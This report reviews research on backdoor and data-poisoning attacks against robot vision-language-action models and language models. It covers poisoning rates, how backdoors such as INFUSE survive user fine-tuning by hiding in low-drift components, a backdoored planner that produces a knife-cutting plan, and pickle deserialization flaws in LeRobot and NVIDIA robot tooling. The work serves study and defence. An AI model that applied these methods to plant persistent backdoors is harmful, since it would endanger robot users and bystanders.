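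Bühler and Schutera call the study a proof of attack and list its limits as one task, one model, one robot and one trigger word. The poisoned episodes also came from the same table, cameras and task as the clean ones. An attacker uploading to a public pool would rarely know the user's setup so well.

Another attack on SmolVLA needed a much larger share of poisoned data. *State Backdoor*, which uses the arm's pose as the trigger, tested five tasks and reported an attack success rate above 90% with 10% of the data poisoned. Higher poisoning rates began to damage normal performance. The 1% figure is therefore not general, even for SmolVLA, possibly because a slightly unusual pose is harder for a model to detect than a word it has never seen.

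### Steering a robot takes more than stopping it

Sending an arm to one posture is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, because the output is the same whatever the cameras show. A targeted backdoor, by contrast, has to guide the robot through a whole task.

*AttackVLA*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues, introduced BackdoorVLA, a targeted attack that poisoned 4% of the demonstrations, or about 20 in a LIBERO suite of 500. When the trigger was present, the robot carried out the attacker's full sequence of actions in 75.4% of trials with OpenVLA, 51.6% with SpatialVLA (a model with added 3D position information) and 48.2% with pi-0-FAST (a version of pi-0 that outputs action tokens). The paper reports an overall average of 58.4%, based on these figures. Elsewhere it gives 43.2% for pi-0-FAST at the same poisoning rate, which would lower the average to 56.7%.

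The team also varied the poisoning rate. The table shows the average attack success rate over the four LIBERO suites.

| Model | 2% poisoned | 4% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 61.1% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| SpatialVLA | 51.1% | 51.6% | 62.7% |
| Pi-0-FAST | 28.1% | 43.2% | 41.4% |

More poison tended to help the attack, but individual results were erratic. For pi-0-FAST on LIBERO-Spatial, the attack's success rate rose from 44.4% to 82.2%, then fell to 41.1%, as the poisoning rate increased. Differences between training runs are a likelier explanation for these swings than the poisoning rate. The clearest gain was on the longest tasks, where the attack's success rate against OpenVLA rose from 7.8% at the lowest poisoning rate to 49.4% at the highest.

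The kind of trigger mattered as well. A word alone achieved 66.7% on average, and an object alone 46.2%.

A real Franka arm backdoored with BackdoorVLA completed the attacker's task in 50% of triggered trials and its normal task in 60% of clean ones. TabVLA, a simpler attack that forces the gripper open, succeeded 93% to 95% of the time on pi-0-FAST in simulation but only 20% of the time on the real arm. Simulated results can greatly overstate how well a backdoor would work on a physical robot.

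### What the 1% study says about contributors

In November 2026, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported a much stronger targeted attack that used less poisoned data. They replaced five of the 500 LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations. OpenVLA-OFT then completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of trials with the trigger. Without the trigger, it completed its own task in 95.2% of trials, compared with a published 97.6% for a clean model. Across four models and four suites, the attack succeeded in 78.2% of trials with the trigger.

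A contributor could not do this by uploading five files, because the attacker has to run the training. Each batch of examples produces a gradient, which sets the direction in which training moves the weights. When the team trained one LoRA adapter on all the demonstrations, the gradients from clean and poisoned demonstrations conflicted 68% of the time. The clean demonstrations dominated the result because they outnumbered the poisoned ones 99 to one.

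Using separate adapters for the two kinds of update, and correcting the poisoned updates to protect normal behaviour, reduced the conflicts to 38%. An honest developer would instead train on all the demonstrations together.

The same paper's comparison experiments provide better evidence about contributors. They tested GoBA and BackdoorVLA at the same 1% rate, with ordinary triggers and ordinary mixed training. The table shows the results with the trigger present, averaged over the four models and four suites.

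| Training | Robot completes the attacker's task | Robot fails its own task |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GoBA, mixed training | 13.0% | 80.2% |
| BackdoorVLA, mixed training | 15.5% | 77.8% |
| Huang, Chen and colleagues' full method | 78.2% | 93.4% |

Five demonstrations in an ordinary training mix were usually enough to make the robot fail, but they seldom made it do what the attacker wanted. This fits the SmolVLA result, where the planted behaviour was also a failure.

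The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between the methods. On OpenVLA-OFT, the full method started from a model that had already finished clean training, while the two older attacks started from OpenVLA's base weights. The older attacks also hurt normal performance more. With GoBA, OpenVLA-OFT completed 81.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with a published 97.1% for a clean model, and a careful user might notice the difference.

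BackdoorVLA's results also vary a lot between the two papers. On OpenVLA, it scored 61.1% with 2% poisoning in its creators' tests, but 10.6% with 1% poisoning in Huang, Chen and colleagues' version. The lower poisoning rate may explain the difference, as may the different target tasks and implementation. Nobody has established a reliable minimum for targeted attacks by contributors.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

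There are two simple ways to extend a small poisoning experiment to a larger dataset. If an attacker needs a fixed share *ρ* of the data, the number of poisoned episodes *n* grows with the total *N*. If an attacker needs a fixed number *k*, the size of the dataset makes no difference:

$$n_{\text{share}} = \rho N, \qquad n_{\text{count}} = k$$

An attacker who must poison 1% of a dataset needs ten times as many poisoned episodes when the dataset is ten times larger. If a fixed number of episodes is enough, adding clean data from honest contributors offers no protection, and large pools become easier targets because they accept more uploads.

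The robot experiments can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned episodes or on their share of the training data. Bühler and Schutera added more poisoned episodes but always used 320 clean ones, so the number and the share rose together. The tests in *AttackVLA* have the same limitation. Separating the two effects would require keeping the number of poisoned episodes constant while changing the amount of clean data.

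In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and tried to plant a backdoor that would make each model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

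Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. With the number of poisoned examples fixed, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the backdoor worked.

*SilentCall* supports the fixed-count rule for a more complicated behaviour, in which a model acting as a software assistant adds a hidden malicious command to its normal work. In 161 fine-tuning runs, Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard. Runs with 750 also failed when those examples made up 49% of the data. Installation became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. However, the amount of clean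 data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test than Souly and colleagues', which covered a hundredfold range.

"Near-constant" therefore means that the number barely changes with dataset size, though it does vary with the model, the behaviour and the stage of training, as the table shows.

| Study | Stage of training | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | LoRA fine-tuning, 1.5 billion parameters | 23 | Backdoor works over 90% of the time |
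| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, 0.6 to 13 billion parameters | 250 | Gibberish after the trigger at every size |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning, 4 billion parameters | About 1,000 | Backdoor commonly installed |

Fewer poisoned examples can also be enough when the model is larger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found that 15 or fewer were enough for a model with 7 billion parameters.

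The most serious qualification comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned a model's pretraining data to make it run an attacker's command, then trained it into a useful assistant through several stages of clean training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number Souly and colleagues needed, only 1.4% of triggered prompts led the finished model to run the command at least once in 32 attempts. With 200 times as many documents, the figure was 20.0%.

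These results come from single training runs, and another kind of trigger did far better at the higher dose, averaging 92.7%. Still, 250 documents is not a safe estimate for behaviour that must be more elaborate than gibberish and last through further training. Souly and colleagues had left open whether their finding would hold for more complex behaviour and whether the behaviour would survive further training.

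### Why a robot episode is not a document

A robot episode is a very different unit from a document because it contains many time steps. At DROID's rate of 15 steps per second, a 15-second episode contains 225 steps, so Bühler and Schutera's three poisoned episodes would contain 675 at that rate and length. Neighbouring steps are too similar to count as independent examples, but the episode count still understates the amount of poisoned data.

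Robot training also repeats its data. OpenVLA's developers went through theirs 27 times. If training draws examples at random, the expected number of times it uses a poisoned one is

$$E = \frac{n}{N} \times S \times B$$

where *n* is now the number of poisoned examples, *N* the total number of examples, *S* the number of training steps and *B* the number of examples per step. In the SmolVLA experiment, poisoned episodes made up 0.93% of the data. Over 40,000 steps, that would mean about 370 uses of poisoned examples even if each step used just one example.

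The fixed-count rule is plausible under this formula if the developer goes through a larger pool the same number of times, because *S* × *B* then grows in proportion to *N* and each poisoned episode is used as often as before. If the developer instead keeps the number of training steps the same, each poisoned episode in a pool ten times larger is used a tenth as often. The attacker would then have to add more episodes to keep *E* constant, much as the fixed-share rule predicts.

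Sampling weights complicate this further, because a poisoned episode in a favoured dataset could count many times over.

### From 323 episodes to a community pool

Bühler and Schutera applied their 1% rate to the 22,900 community episodes used for SmolVLA and estimated that an attacker would need about 230 poisoned episodes. The 481 datasets in that pool average 48 episodes each, so five poisoned datasets of average size would be enough. The attack also reuses existing recordings, so the attacker wouldn't need a robot.

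The table compares what the two rules predict for SmolVLA's pool and two others.

| Pool | Episodes | Fixed share of 1% | Fixed count of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA's community data | 22,900 | 229 | 3 |
| MolmoAct2's community data | 38,059 | 381 | 3 |
| OpenVLA's training data | 970,000 | 9,700 | 3 |

The 230 episodes and Souly and colleagues' 250 documents are close only by coincidence, and neither number confirms the other. The 230 comes from assuming a fixed share of poisoned data, and the same share of OpenVLA's data would be 9,700 episodes. Souly and colleagues' experiments found that the share hardly mattered, and their 250 documents teach a language model to write gibberish. Bühler and Schutera cite this fixed-count result as a reason for concern but use a fixed share for their projection, and say it is still an open question whether the effect holds at that scale.

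Both projections also assume that the poisoned episodes reach the model unchanged, but if instructions are rewritten, an unusual trigger word might be removed. A trigger in the images would be more likely to remain, though such triggers were less effective on average in the *AttackVLA* tests.

The planted behaviour would also have to work in a community pool, which covers many tasks, rooms and camera positions, and often more than one type of robot. Bühler and Schutera's model needed to learn an exception to only one task on one arm. Backdoors may not transfer between robots as well as the useful skills in Open X-Embodiment did.

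Finally, the backdoor would have to last until somebody used the robot. Bühler and Schutera poisoned the last stage of training and tested the model immediately afterwards. Poisoned demonstrations in a shared dataset would enter earlier, during robot training, and most users would then fine-tune the model on their own clean demonstrations. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further clean training gradually weakened a backdoor.

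### Whether anyone has poisoned a large robot pool

Published reviews list no experiment that poisoned a large pool of demonstrations, trained a base VLA on it and then tested the robot. The survey by Li, Yin and colleagues covers seven training-time attacks on VLAs and warns that developers often fine-tune on data from unvetted sources. Its warning about small amounts of poison refers to fine-tuning datasets. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), another survey, separates attackers who only poison data from those who manipulate training. It lists LIBERO, whose suites have 500 demonstrations each, as the test bed for most of the VLA attacks in both groups. INFUSE plants a backdoor in a base model, but its attacker edits the model directly instead of contributing poisoned demonstrations to a pool.

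The danger to large data pools is therefore an inference from small robot experiments and large language-model experiments. The inference is credible enough to justify checking where contributed data comes from, but not to say how many poisoned episodes would be enough.

A direct test would keep the number of poisoned episodes fixed, increase the clean data from a few hundred episodes to tens of thousands, and repeat each training run with several seeds. It would then fine-tune the models on clean demonstrations, as ordinary users do. Doing this with OpenVLA would take a lot of compute, since one round of robot training took 21,500 GPU-hours. SmolVLA would be a more practical starting point, because its community pool has about one-fortieth as many episodes.

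## Whether a backdoor survives the user's own fine-tuning

Experiments suggest that fine-tuning a downloaded checkpoint on the user's own clean demonstrations can overwrite simple backdoors, but it fails badly against attackers who plan for it. The argument that downloaded checkpoints are safe because most users retrain them rests on assumptions that do not hold against such attackers.

### What the argument assumes

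This argument applies only if the user fine-tunes the model. Someone who owns a pair of YAM arms can install the volunteer's version of GR00T N1.7 and run it without further training. The risk is even greater with adapters, because people often download one to avoid doing their own training. *From Prompt to Physical Action* describes an attack in which a company loads a compromised adapter into a working system and does no further training that could remove the backdoor.

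To remove a backdoor, fine-tuning also has to change the weights that hold it, but many methods leave large parts of the model unchanged. NVIDIA's tutorial for GR00T N1.7 keeps the language model frozen, so a backdoor there would remain intact. LoRA also leaves the original weights *W* unchanged and adds a product *BA* to them. This product may happen to cancel the effect of the attacker's changes to *W*, but it doesn't erase them.

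Finally, the argument holds only if clean data pushes the model away from the backdoor. The training loss measures errors only in the situations the user recorded. If none of the recordings contains the trigger, a backdoor that stays inactive without it adds nothing to the loss, so lowering the loss does not require removing it. An everyday object is a riskier trigger for the attacker, because it might appear in the user's recordings, which would then teach the model the correct behaviour.

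Clean training can still damage a backdoor by accident, since the weights move for other reasons. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse this effect in language models with an approximation that holds for small changes. In simplified notation, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{b}(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}_{b}(\theta) + g_b \cdot \Delta\theta$$

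The backdoor loss 𝓛_b is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's behaviour. Δθ is the change that clean training makes to the weights, and *g_b* is the direction in which the backdoor loss rises fastest. The last term multiplies the two weight by weight and sums the results. If the sum is large and positive, the backdoor weakens; if it is close to zero, the backdoor survives; and if it is negative, clean training strengthens the backdoor. A backdoor that starts with a very low loss can also tolerate a larger increase before it stops working.

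### Two tests of BadVLA

*BadVLA*, from 2025, was the first backdoor attack designed for VLAs. Its training loss cut the similarity between the model's representations of normal and triggered images from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The rest of the model is trained only on clean demonstrations, so it never learns to handle the representations of triggered images. When the trigger appears, the arm starts normally, then gradually drifts off course and misses the object. On OpenVLA, the average attack success rate was 96% to 98%, depending on the kind of trigger.

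BadVLA also tested whether the backdoor survived further training. Models with a backdoor planted on one LIBERO suite were fine-tuned on clean data from another. Across the 12 combinations of old and new suite, the attack success rate averaged 93%, with a low of 71.2%. The paper concluded that backdoors in pretrained models can survive adaptation to new tasks.

Zhou and colleagues got a very different result in early 2026. After they planted BadVLA's backdoor in a base model and fine-tuned the model on clean data, the average attack success rate on the same four suites was only 31.7%.

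Freezing part of the model may explain the difference. BadVLA protects its backdoor by freezing the altered part while the rest trains. If that part also stayed frozen in the fine-tuning test, the simulated user's training left the attacker's changes intact. *BadVLA* does not specify whether it did, but Zhou and colleagues criticise the method for assuming that the attacker can influence the user's training. Zhou and colleagues also used a different starting point, planting the backdoor while training on LIBERO-90, a separate set of 90 tasks, which is closer to how a base model is made.

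Their test is more realistic, since an independent user has no reason to preserve the backdoor. But the attack they tested competes with their own, so they had less reason to tune it well, and 31.7% may be too low.

BadVLA is also of little use to an attacker who can only upload data. Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *ATAAT*, adapted it to work under that limit and measured a success rate of 13.1% on LIBERO-Spatial. The rate may have dropped partly because they counted an attack as successful only if it produced a specific malicious action, which the original BadVLA never tries to do.

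### INFUSE and the parts that barely change

Zhou and colleagues designed INFUSE for the publisher of a base checkpoint, who never sees the user's data. They began by measuring how much each part of OpenVLA-OFT changes when a user fine-tunes it. One of their measures is the average change per weight:

$$D = \frac{|\theta_1' - \theta_1| + |\theta_2' - \theta_2| + \dots + |\theta_N' - \theta_N|}{N}$$

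Here *N* is the number of weights in the part, and the prime marks each weight's value after fine-tuning. They also measured how much the part's internal representations changed.

The image encoders, the projector and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the small network that feeds in the arm's joint readings. This is probably because a base VLA already recognises most of the objects and words in a new task, while the movements have to fit a particular setup.

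The attack confines the backdoor to the parts of the model that fine-tuning changes least. In the approximation above, Δθ is tiny wherever the backdoor is stored, so the last term stays small. The user's fine-tuning mostly changes the action head, which learns to carry out the new task using representations that the attacker has already corrupted.

The table shows average attack success rates after clean fine-tuning, all calculated with BadVLA's formula. SimplerEnv simulates real robot setups, in this case a WidowX arm.

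| Model and test | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, four LIBERO suites | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| Pi-0.5, four LIBERO suites | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, four SimplerEnv tasks | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, three tasks on a real Franka arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

A user would be unlikely to notice the backdoor in ordinary tests. On LIBERO, the attacked OpenVLA model completed 95.0% of tasks without the trigger, compared with 96.4% for a clean model. The clean model still succeeded at least 93% of the time with the trigger object in the scene, so the object was not simply getting in the way.

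The best evidence for the explanation comes from Zhou and colleagues, who repeated the attack on OpenVLA with the backdoor in different parts of the model and then applied clean fine-tuning each time.

| Where the attacker put the backdoor | Attack success rate after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Only the parts that change least | 95.3% |
| The whole model | 42.2% |
| Only the parts that change most | 10.8% |

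The backdoor's location can't fully explain whether it survives, though. BadVLA's backdoor on OpenVLA sits in the projector, one of the stable parts, and it still faded. This is probably because BadVLA doesn't train the model to respond to the trigger in a specific way. It relies on the rest of the model mishandling an unfamiliar representation, and further training can change that response. INFUSE, by contrast, trains the model on demonstrations of the malicious behaviour.

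### Simple backdoors mostly fade

Zhou and colleagues also tested basic data poisoning, which pairs a fixed visual patch with a wrong action. After clean fine-tuning, its average success rate on LIBERO was 7.8%. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern in small language models. Clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate of a simple backdoor to zero in one model and below 5% in another, while backdoors with optimised triggers persisted.

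Somebody who uploads poisoned demonstrations to a shared dataset can't choose which weights will store the backdoor, because the developer's training determines that. The results for simple poisoning and for the whole-model version of INFUSE are therefore better than the 95.3% for judging whether a contributor's backdoor would survive. They suggest that a user's fine-tuning would often weaken such a backdoor considerably, but a robot that still fails in a fifth or a third of triggered trials is not safe.

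A malicious publisher of a base checkpoint is a much more serious threat because they can choose where to store the backdoor, test it against different kinds of user fine-tuning before release, and publish only a version that survives.

### What the surviving backdoor does

On the real arm, the tasks were knocking an object over, covering it with a towel and putting it in a box. With the trigger object present, the clean model succeeded in only 29% of trials and the attacked model in about 5%. The attack still scored 79.8% because the formula measures the relative drop, even though the robot would have failed most trials without the attack. In SimplerEnv, a fall in success rate from 16.5% to 1.0% on one task counted as an attack success rate of 82.1%. The LIBERO results are more convincing because the clean model nearly always succeeded.

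These figures also count any failure as a success for the attacker. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the path of the robot's hand, they found that the user's fine-tuning had partly corrected the malicious movement, but the path was still wrong enough to make the task fail.

In November 2026, Huang, Chen and colleagues tested whether clean fine-tuning would stop their backdoored OpenVLA-OFT from completing the attacker's chosen task.

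| Clean fine-tuning steps | Completes the attacker's task with the trigger | Completes its own task without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 | 77.4% | 94.6% |
| 5,000 | 73.4% | 90.2% |

A whole sequence of malicious movements can also survive clean training. The attack's success rate fell by nine percentage points over the first 1,000 steps, and by only four more over the next 4,000. Meanwhile, the robot got worse at its normal work, so a user could not count on removing the backdoor by training for longer. This attacker had complete control of the original training, as the attacker in INFUSE does.

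### Why forgetting and persistence can both happen

These results seem to conflict with the evidence on catastrophic forgetting. Robot training left OpenVLA scoring zero on 10 of 12 tests of image understanding. If training can erase that much of a backbone's earlier ability, we would expect it to erase a backdoor in the same backbone too.

The two findings come from different stages of training. The forgetting happened when developers turned a vision-language model into a robot controller. For OpenVLA, this took about 180 times as much computing time as the longest task fine-tuning, and the model had to learn an entirely new kind of output. Task fine-tuning starts from a model that can already control a robot. INFUSE inserts its backdoor after the more destructive first stage and measures changes only during task fine-tuning.

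Tests of forgetting score a model's answers or its success on old tasks, while Zhou and colleagues' drift measure records how far its weights move. A model can lose an ability even if its backbone barely changes. GR00T N1.5, for example, forgot earlier tasks while its backbone stayed frozen. In a language model with billions of weights, very small changes to each could also add up to a large change in output. Low drift makes a backdoor more likely to survive but doesn't guarantee that it will.

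This suggests that a backdoor planted in a vision-language model before robot training would be much harder to preserve than INFUSE's, because it would first have to survive robot training, which erases much of what the model learned earlier. INFUSE's experiments don't cover this case.

### Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

Some developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at tasks. The best evidence on whether this removes backdoors comes from language models that fix software. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor that made such a model send a file of passwords to an attacker when the code contained a certain comment. They then fine-tuned the model on clean examples for 3,000 steps and applied reinforcement learning for another 150 steps.

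The table shows in how many of 100 cases the trigger produced the malicious command. The attacker trained the "reinforced" backdoor further before release so that it would last.

| Model and backdoor | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion, ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion, ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 3 billion, reinforced | 21% | 22% |
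| 7 billion, reinforced | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion, reinforced | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoor had worked every time before the clean fine-tuning, so the clean fine-tuning caused most of the drop in its success rate. Reinforcement learning then barely changed the rate, and differences of one or two cases in 100 are well within chance. In a variant of the test with the trigger placed earlier, one model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, which is also a small number of cases. Zhan and colleagues found that more fine-tuning on the same clean data could weaken the 7-billion-parameter model's backdoor further without removing it.

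Reinforcement learning probably has so little effect because the trigger doesn't appear while the model is practising, so training never penalises the malicious behaviour. The same should apply to robots, but if the trigger is an everyday object, a robot practising in a real kitchen may encounter it by chance. The robot would then fail, and training would discourage the behaviour that caused the failure. Whether this happens often enough to matter is an open question.

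Adapting a model can even activate a backdoor. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in image classifiers, and it stays dormant until the user customises the model.

### A planner from a third party

Some robots use a language model to break a request into steps and a separate model to carry them out. Fine-tuning the model that moves the arm does not affect a backdoor in the language model.

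*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated an attack on such a planner. The Binghamton University team presented it at the robotics conference IROS in 2026. In their setup, the robot sends its requests to a large language model on a central server, which the attacker can't tamper with. To adapt this model to a setting such as a kitchen, a company trains a soft prompt, a series of 64 learned vectors that the software puts in front of each request. The backdoor is in the soft prompt, so inspecting the language model would not reveal it. In the paper, the language model itself stays clean, contrary to a Popular Science report that the researchers had planted the backdoor there.

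The attacker either trains the soft prompt for the company or supplies the training data for it. Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* quotes one of the researchers, Adnan Siraj Rakin, as saying that many robotics companies don't train their own language models. They may rely on a third party with the necessary expertise or computing power.

Al Nahian and colleagues tested the attack on seven language models, with two trigger words for each. The attack success rate was between 97.3% and 100%. It measures the share of the attacker's steps that appear in the plan:

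$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{malicious steps produced}}{m \times n}$$

where *m* is the number of steps in the malicious plan and *n* the number of triggered requests. One such plan was to find a knife, grab it and cut a hand. A plan with only the first two steps would score 67%, although it harms nobody. At these success rates, however, the distinction matters little. Even if every missing step in the 97.3% result were the cut, about 92% of the plans would still include it.

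The attack also left normal planning largely intact. The team took plans from five of the language models for six household tasks and ran them in a simulator, without the trigger. For all five models, average success was slightly higher with the backdoored prompts than with clean ones. Results on individual tasks varied a lot, and success on one fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, but a company with no clean version for comparison would have trouble recognising that drop as a warning sign.

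In a laboratory demonstration, the researchers asked a real robot arm to serve an apple and added a trigger word. The robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and moved to cut a toy hand. This shows that a robot can carry out the malicious plan, but one demonstration provides little evidence of how reliably it would do so.

MuTRAP does not test persistence the way INFUSE does, because the soft prompt is normally trained last. If the company later trained the prompt on its own clean data, the backdoor might fade like other simple backdoors. Most of the protection would have to come from other measures, such as software that checks each plan before the robot acts on it.

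### Tests that would settle more

The robot experiments cover a narrow range of users. Most of them simulate fine-tuning on LIBERO, where the tasks, arm and camera views resemble those the attacker trained on. Fine-tuning for a different robot, camera or room would probably change the image encoders more, which might weaken a backdoor stored there. Full fine-tuning could also have a different effect from LoRA, because it can change every original weight directly.

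A better experiment would fine-tune one backdoored checkpoint with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, for increasing numbers of steps, and on recordings from increasingly different robots. After each run, it would measure how often the robot fails its task and how often it completes the attacker's task. It would also include a clean checkpoint trained in the same way. Adding a round of reinforcement learning would show whether the language-model results carry over to robots.

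Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to get. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reported that researchers had no record of BadBone in deployed systems. For robots, a lack of known cases would be weak reassurance. A robot that drops an object when a certain mug is on the table looks much like one that sometimes drops things, and few owners would think to check whether the mug is the cause.

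## Software flaws and unverified files in the sharing tools

Some of the tools for sharing and running robot models can let an attacker run code on a user's computer, either when the user opens a file or when a network service receives a message. The attacker doesn't need to poison training data or wait for a trigger, and fine-tuning, which can weaken a backdoor, doesn't stop the code from running. The code can do whatever the user's own software can do, such as copying passwords, replacing a checkpoint or sending commands directly to the robot's arm.

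Ordinary security practice can fix these problems. A software update removes a flaw for everyone who installs it, but it does not change the model's weights or anything hidden in them.

### Why loading a file can run code

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them. Python can rebuild some objects only by calling a function, so a pickle file can specify a function and its inputs. Python calls that function while loading the file. If an attacker specifies a function that runs system commands, those commands run before the user can inspect the loaded weights.

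PyTorch, the library behind most robot models, long saved weights this way. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, its loading function by default accepts only weights and a few simple types of data. Version 0.6.0 of Hugging Face's robotics library LeRobot works with PyTorch 2.7 to 2.11 (*LeRobot v0.6.0*, 2026), so its users get the stricter default unless a program turns it off.

Malicious checkpoints are still a practical concern in other software. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in a general AI toolkit that let a malicious file run code when the toolkit loaded it as a checkpoint. Deserialization means turning stored or transmitted data back into objects a program can use.

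Hugging Face created the safetensors format to avoid this danger. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each weight matrix's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest is raw numbers, which the loader copies into memory. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix stored at two bytes per number, the header gives the positions where its 33,554,432 bytes start and end. The format leaves out pickle's instructions for rebuilding objects, so a file can't include instructions to call a function.

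Safetensors does not protect against a learned backdoor. The weights that INFUSE alters, for example, are ordinary numbers that load as safely as clean ones.

### Code supplied with a model

A model's weights need code that describes how to combine them. Transformers, Hugging Face's general model library, contains this code for many common designs. For others, the user can turn on a setting named `trust_remote_code`, which lets the library download Python files from the model's repository and run them. OpenVLA's published instructions use this setting.

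A user who turns on the option to run a repository's code gives the repository's owner the same access as any other program on the computer. Even if the owner is honest, someone who takes over the owner's account could change the code, and the user's computer might run the new version after the next download. Storing the weights as safetensors doesn't prevent this, because the code is in separate files.

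Code that comes with an established library is safer to use. LeRobot 0.6.0 includes its own implementations of GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, so users mainly have to trust LeRobot's maintainers. But the same release lets developers distribute models as plugin packages without submitting the code to those maintainers, so anyone who installs a plugin has to trust its author.

### The LeRobot flaw

Many robots are too small to carry the computer their model needs. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* describes how LeRobot solves this by dividing the work between two programs. PolicyServer runs the model on a powerful machine, and RobotClient carries out one chunk of movements while the server computes the next. The robot finishes tasks about twice as fast because it never waits for the model.

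In LeRobot versions up to 0.5.1, the server and client used pickle to read each other's messages. The connection was not encrypted, and neither program checked who was sending the data. An attacker who could reach them over the network could run code on either one, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), which lists the flaw as CVE-2026-25874. The US national vulnerability database entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), and the GitHub advisory reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-f7vj-73pm-m822* (2026) give the same description.

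This flaw was in the service that runs models, not in datasets or checkpoints. It did not affect people who only downloaded demonstrations or fine-tuned a model without starting the service.

VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 9 or more is critical. The flaw scores 9.8 on the older version 3.1. Both scores are high because an attacker can exploit it over a network without a password or any action by the victim. They don't reflect what the robot might do afterwards. In GCVE's record, the optional field for physical safety is blank, and harm to other connected systems is scored as none.

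The severity score also does not measure how likely an attack is. In April 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted that a demonstration of the attack existed and that attackers could automate it. But on 30 September a statistical forecast in the same record put the chance of real attacks in the following 30 days at about 1%.

### Seven months from report to release

A researcher using the name "chenpinji" reported the problem to LeRobot in December 2025, according to The Hacker News. The team acknowledged the risk in January and said that this part of the code was experimental and needed an almost complete rewrite. Valentin Lobstein of the security company VulnCheck found the same flaw independently. The flaw became public on 27 February 2026, and the official record followed on 23 April, when users still had no fix.

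Steven Palma, LeRobot's technical lead, said deployment security had not been a strong focus because people had mainly used the library for research and prototypes. That is understandable for a laboratory tool, but LeRobot's developers knew about pickle's dangers. Lobstein pointed out that their own company had created safetensors to avoid those dangers, and that comments in the code silenced the automatic warnings about pickle.

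VulnCheck lists version 0.6.0 as the planned fix. Hugging Face released it on 7 July, about seven months after the first report, but did not mention the flaw in the announcement. The evidence that 0.6.0 fixed the flaw is indirect. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists nine affected releases, from 0.3.2 to 0.5.1. Its maintainers last modified the entry on 16 July and did not add 0.6.0. Users should upgrade, but it would also be sensible to keep the service on a private network.

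### Similar flaws in NVIDIA's robot software

NVIDIA's software for GR00T had a very similar problem. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw that let a remote attacker run code with full administrator rights without logging in. Zero Day Initiative is a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers. It reported the flaw in May 2025 and published the advisory on 20 August, when NVIDIA had an update available.

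The next day, NVIDIA received a second report on the same component from the same researcher. Zero Day Initiative (2025) published it on 4 December, again with an update. The two advisories describe the flaw in identical words, so the first repair was probably incomplete. The server's login check followed the same pattern. *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T secure_server Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (Zero Day Initiative, 2025) reported in August that attackers could bypass the check, and Zero Day Initiative published another bypass in December.

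Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's toolkit for training robots in simulation, also had a deserialization flaw. *CVE-2025-33210* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, gives it a score of 9.0 and lists versions before 2.3.0 as affected. heise online's *Security gaps* reported no signs of attacks when NVIDIA released its patches.

Developers repeatedly wrote code that loaded outside data as though it came from a trusted colleague. This causes little trouble on one researcher's computer, but the code becomes dangerous when a company connects it to a network that includes robots.

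### Hashes and pinned versions

Even with a patched toolkit, users need a way to check that a downloaded dataset or checkpoint is the one its publisher released. This requires provenance, a verifiable record of who made a file and what has changed since.

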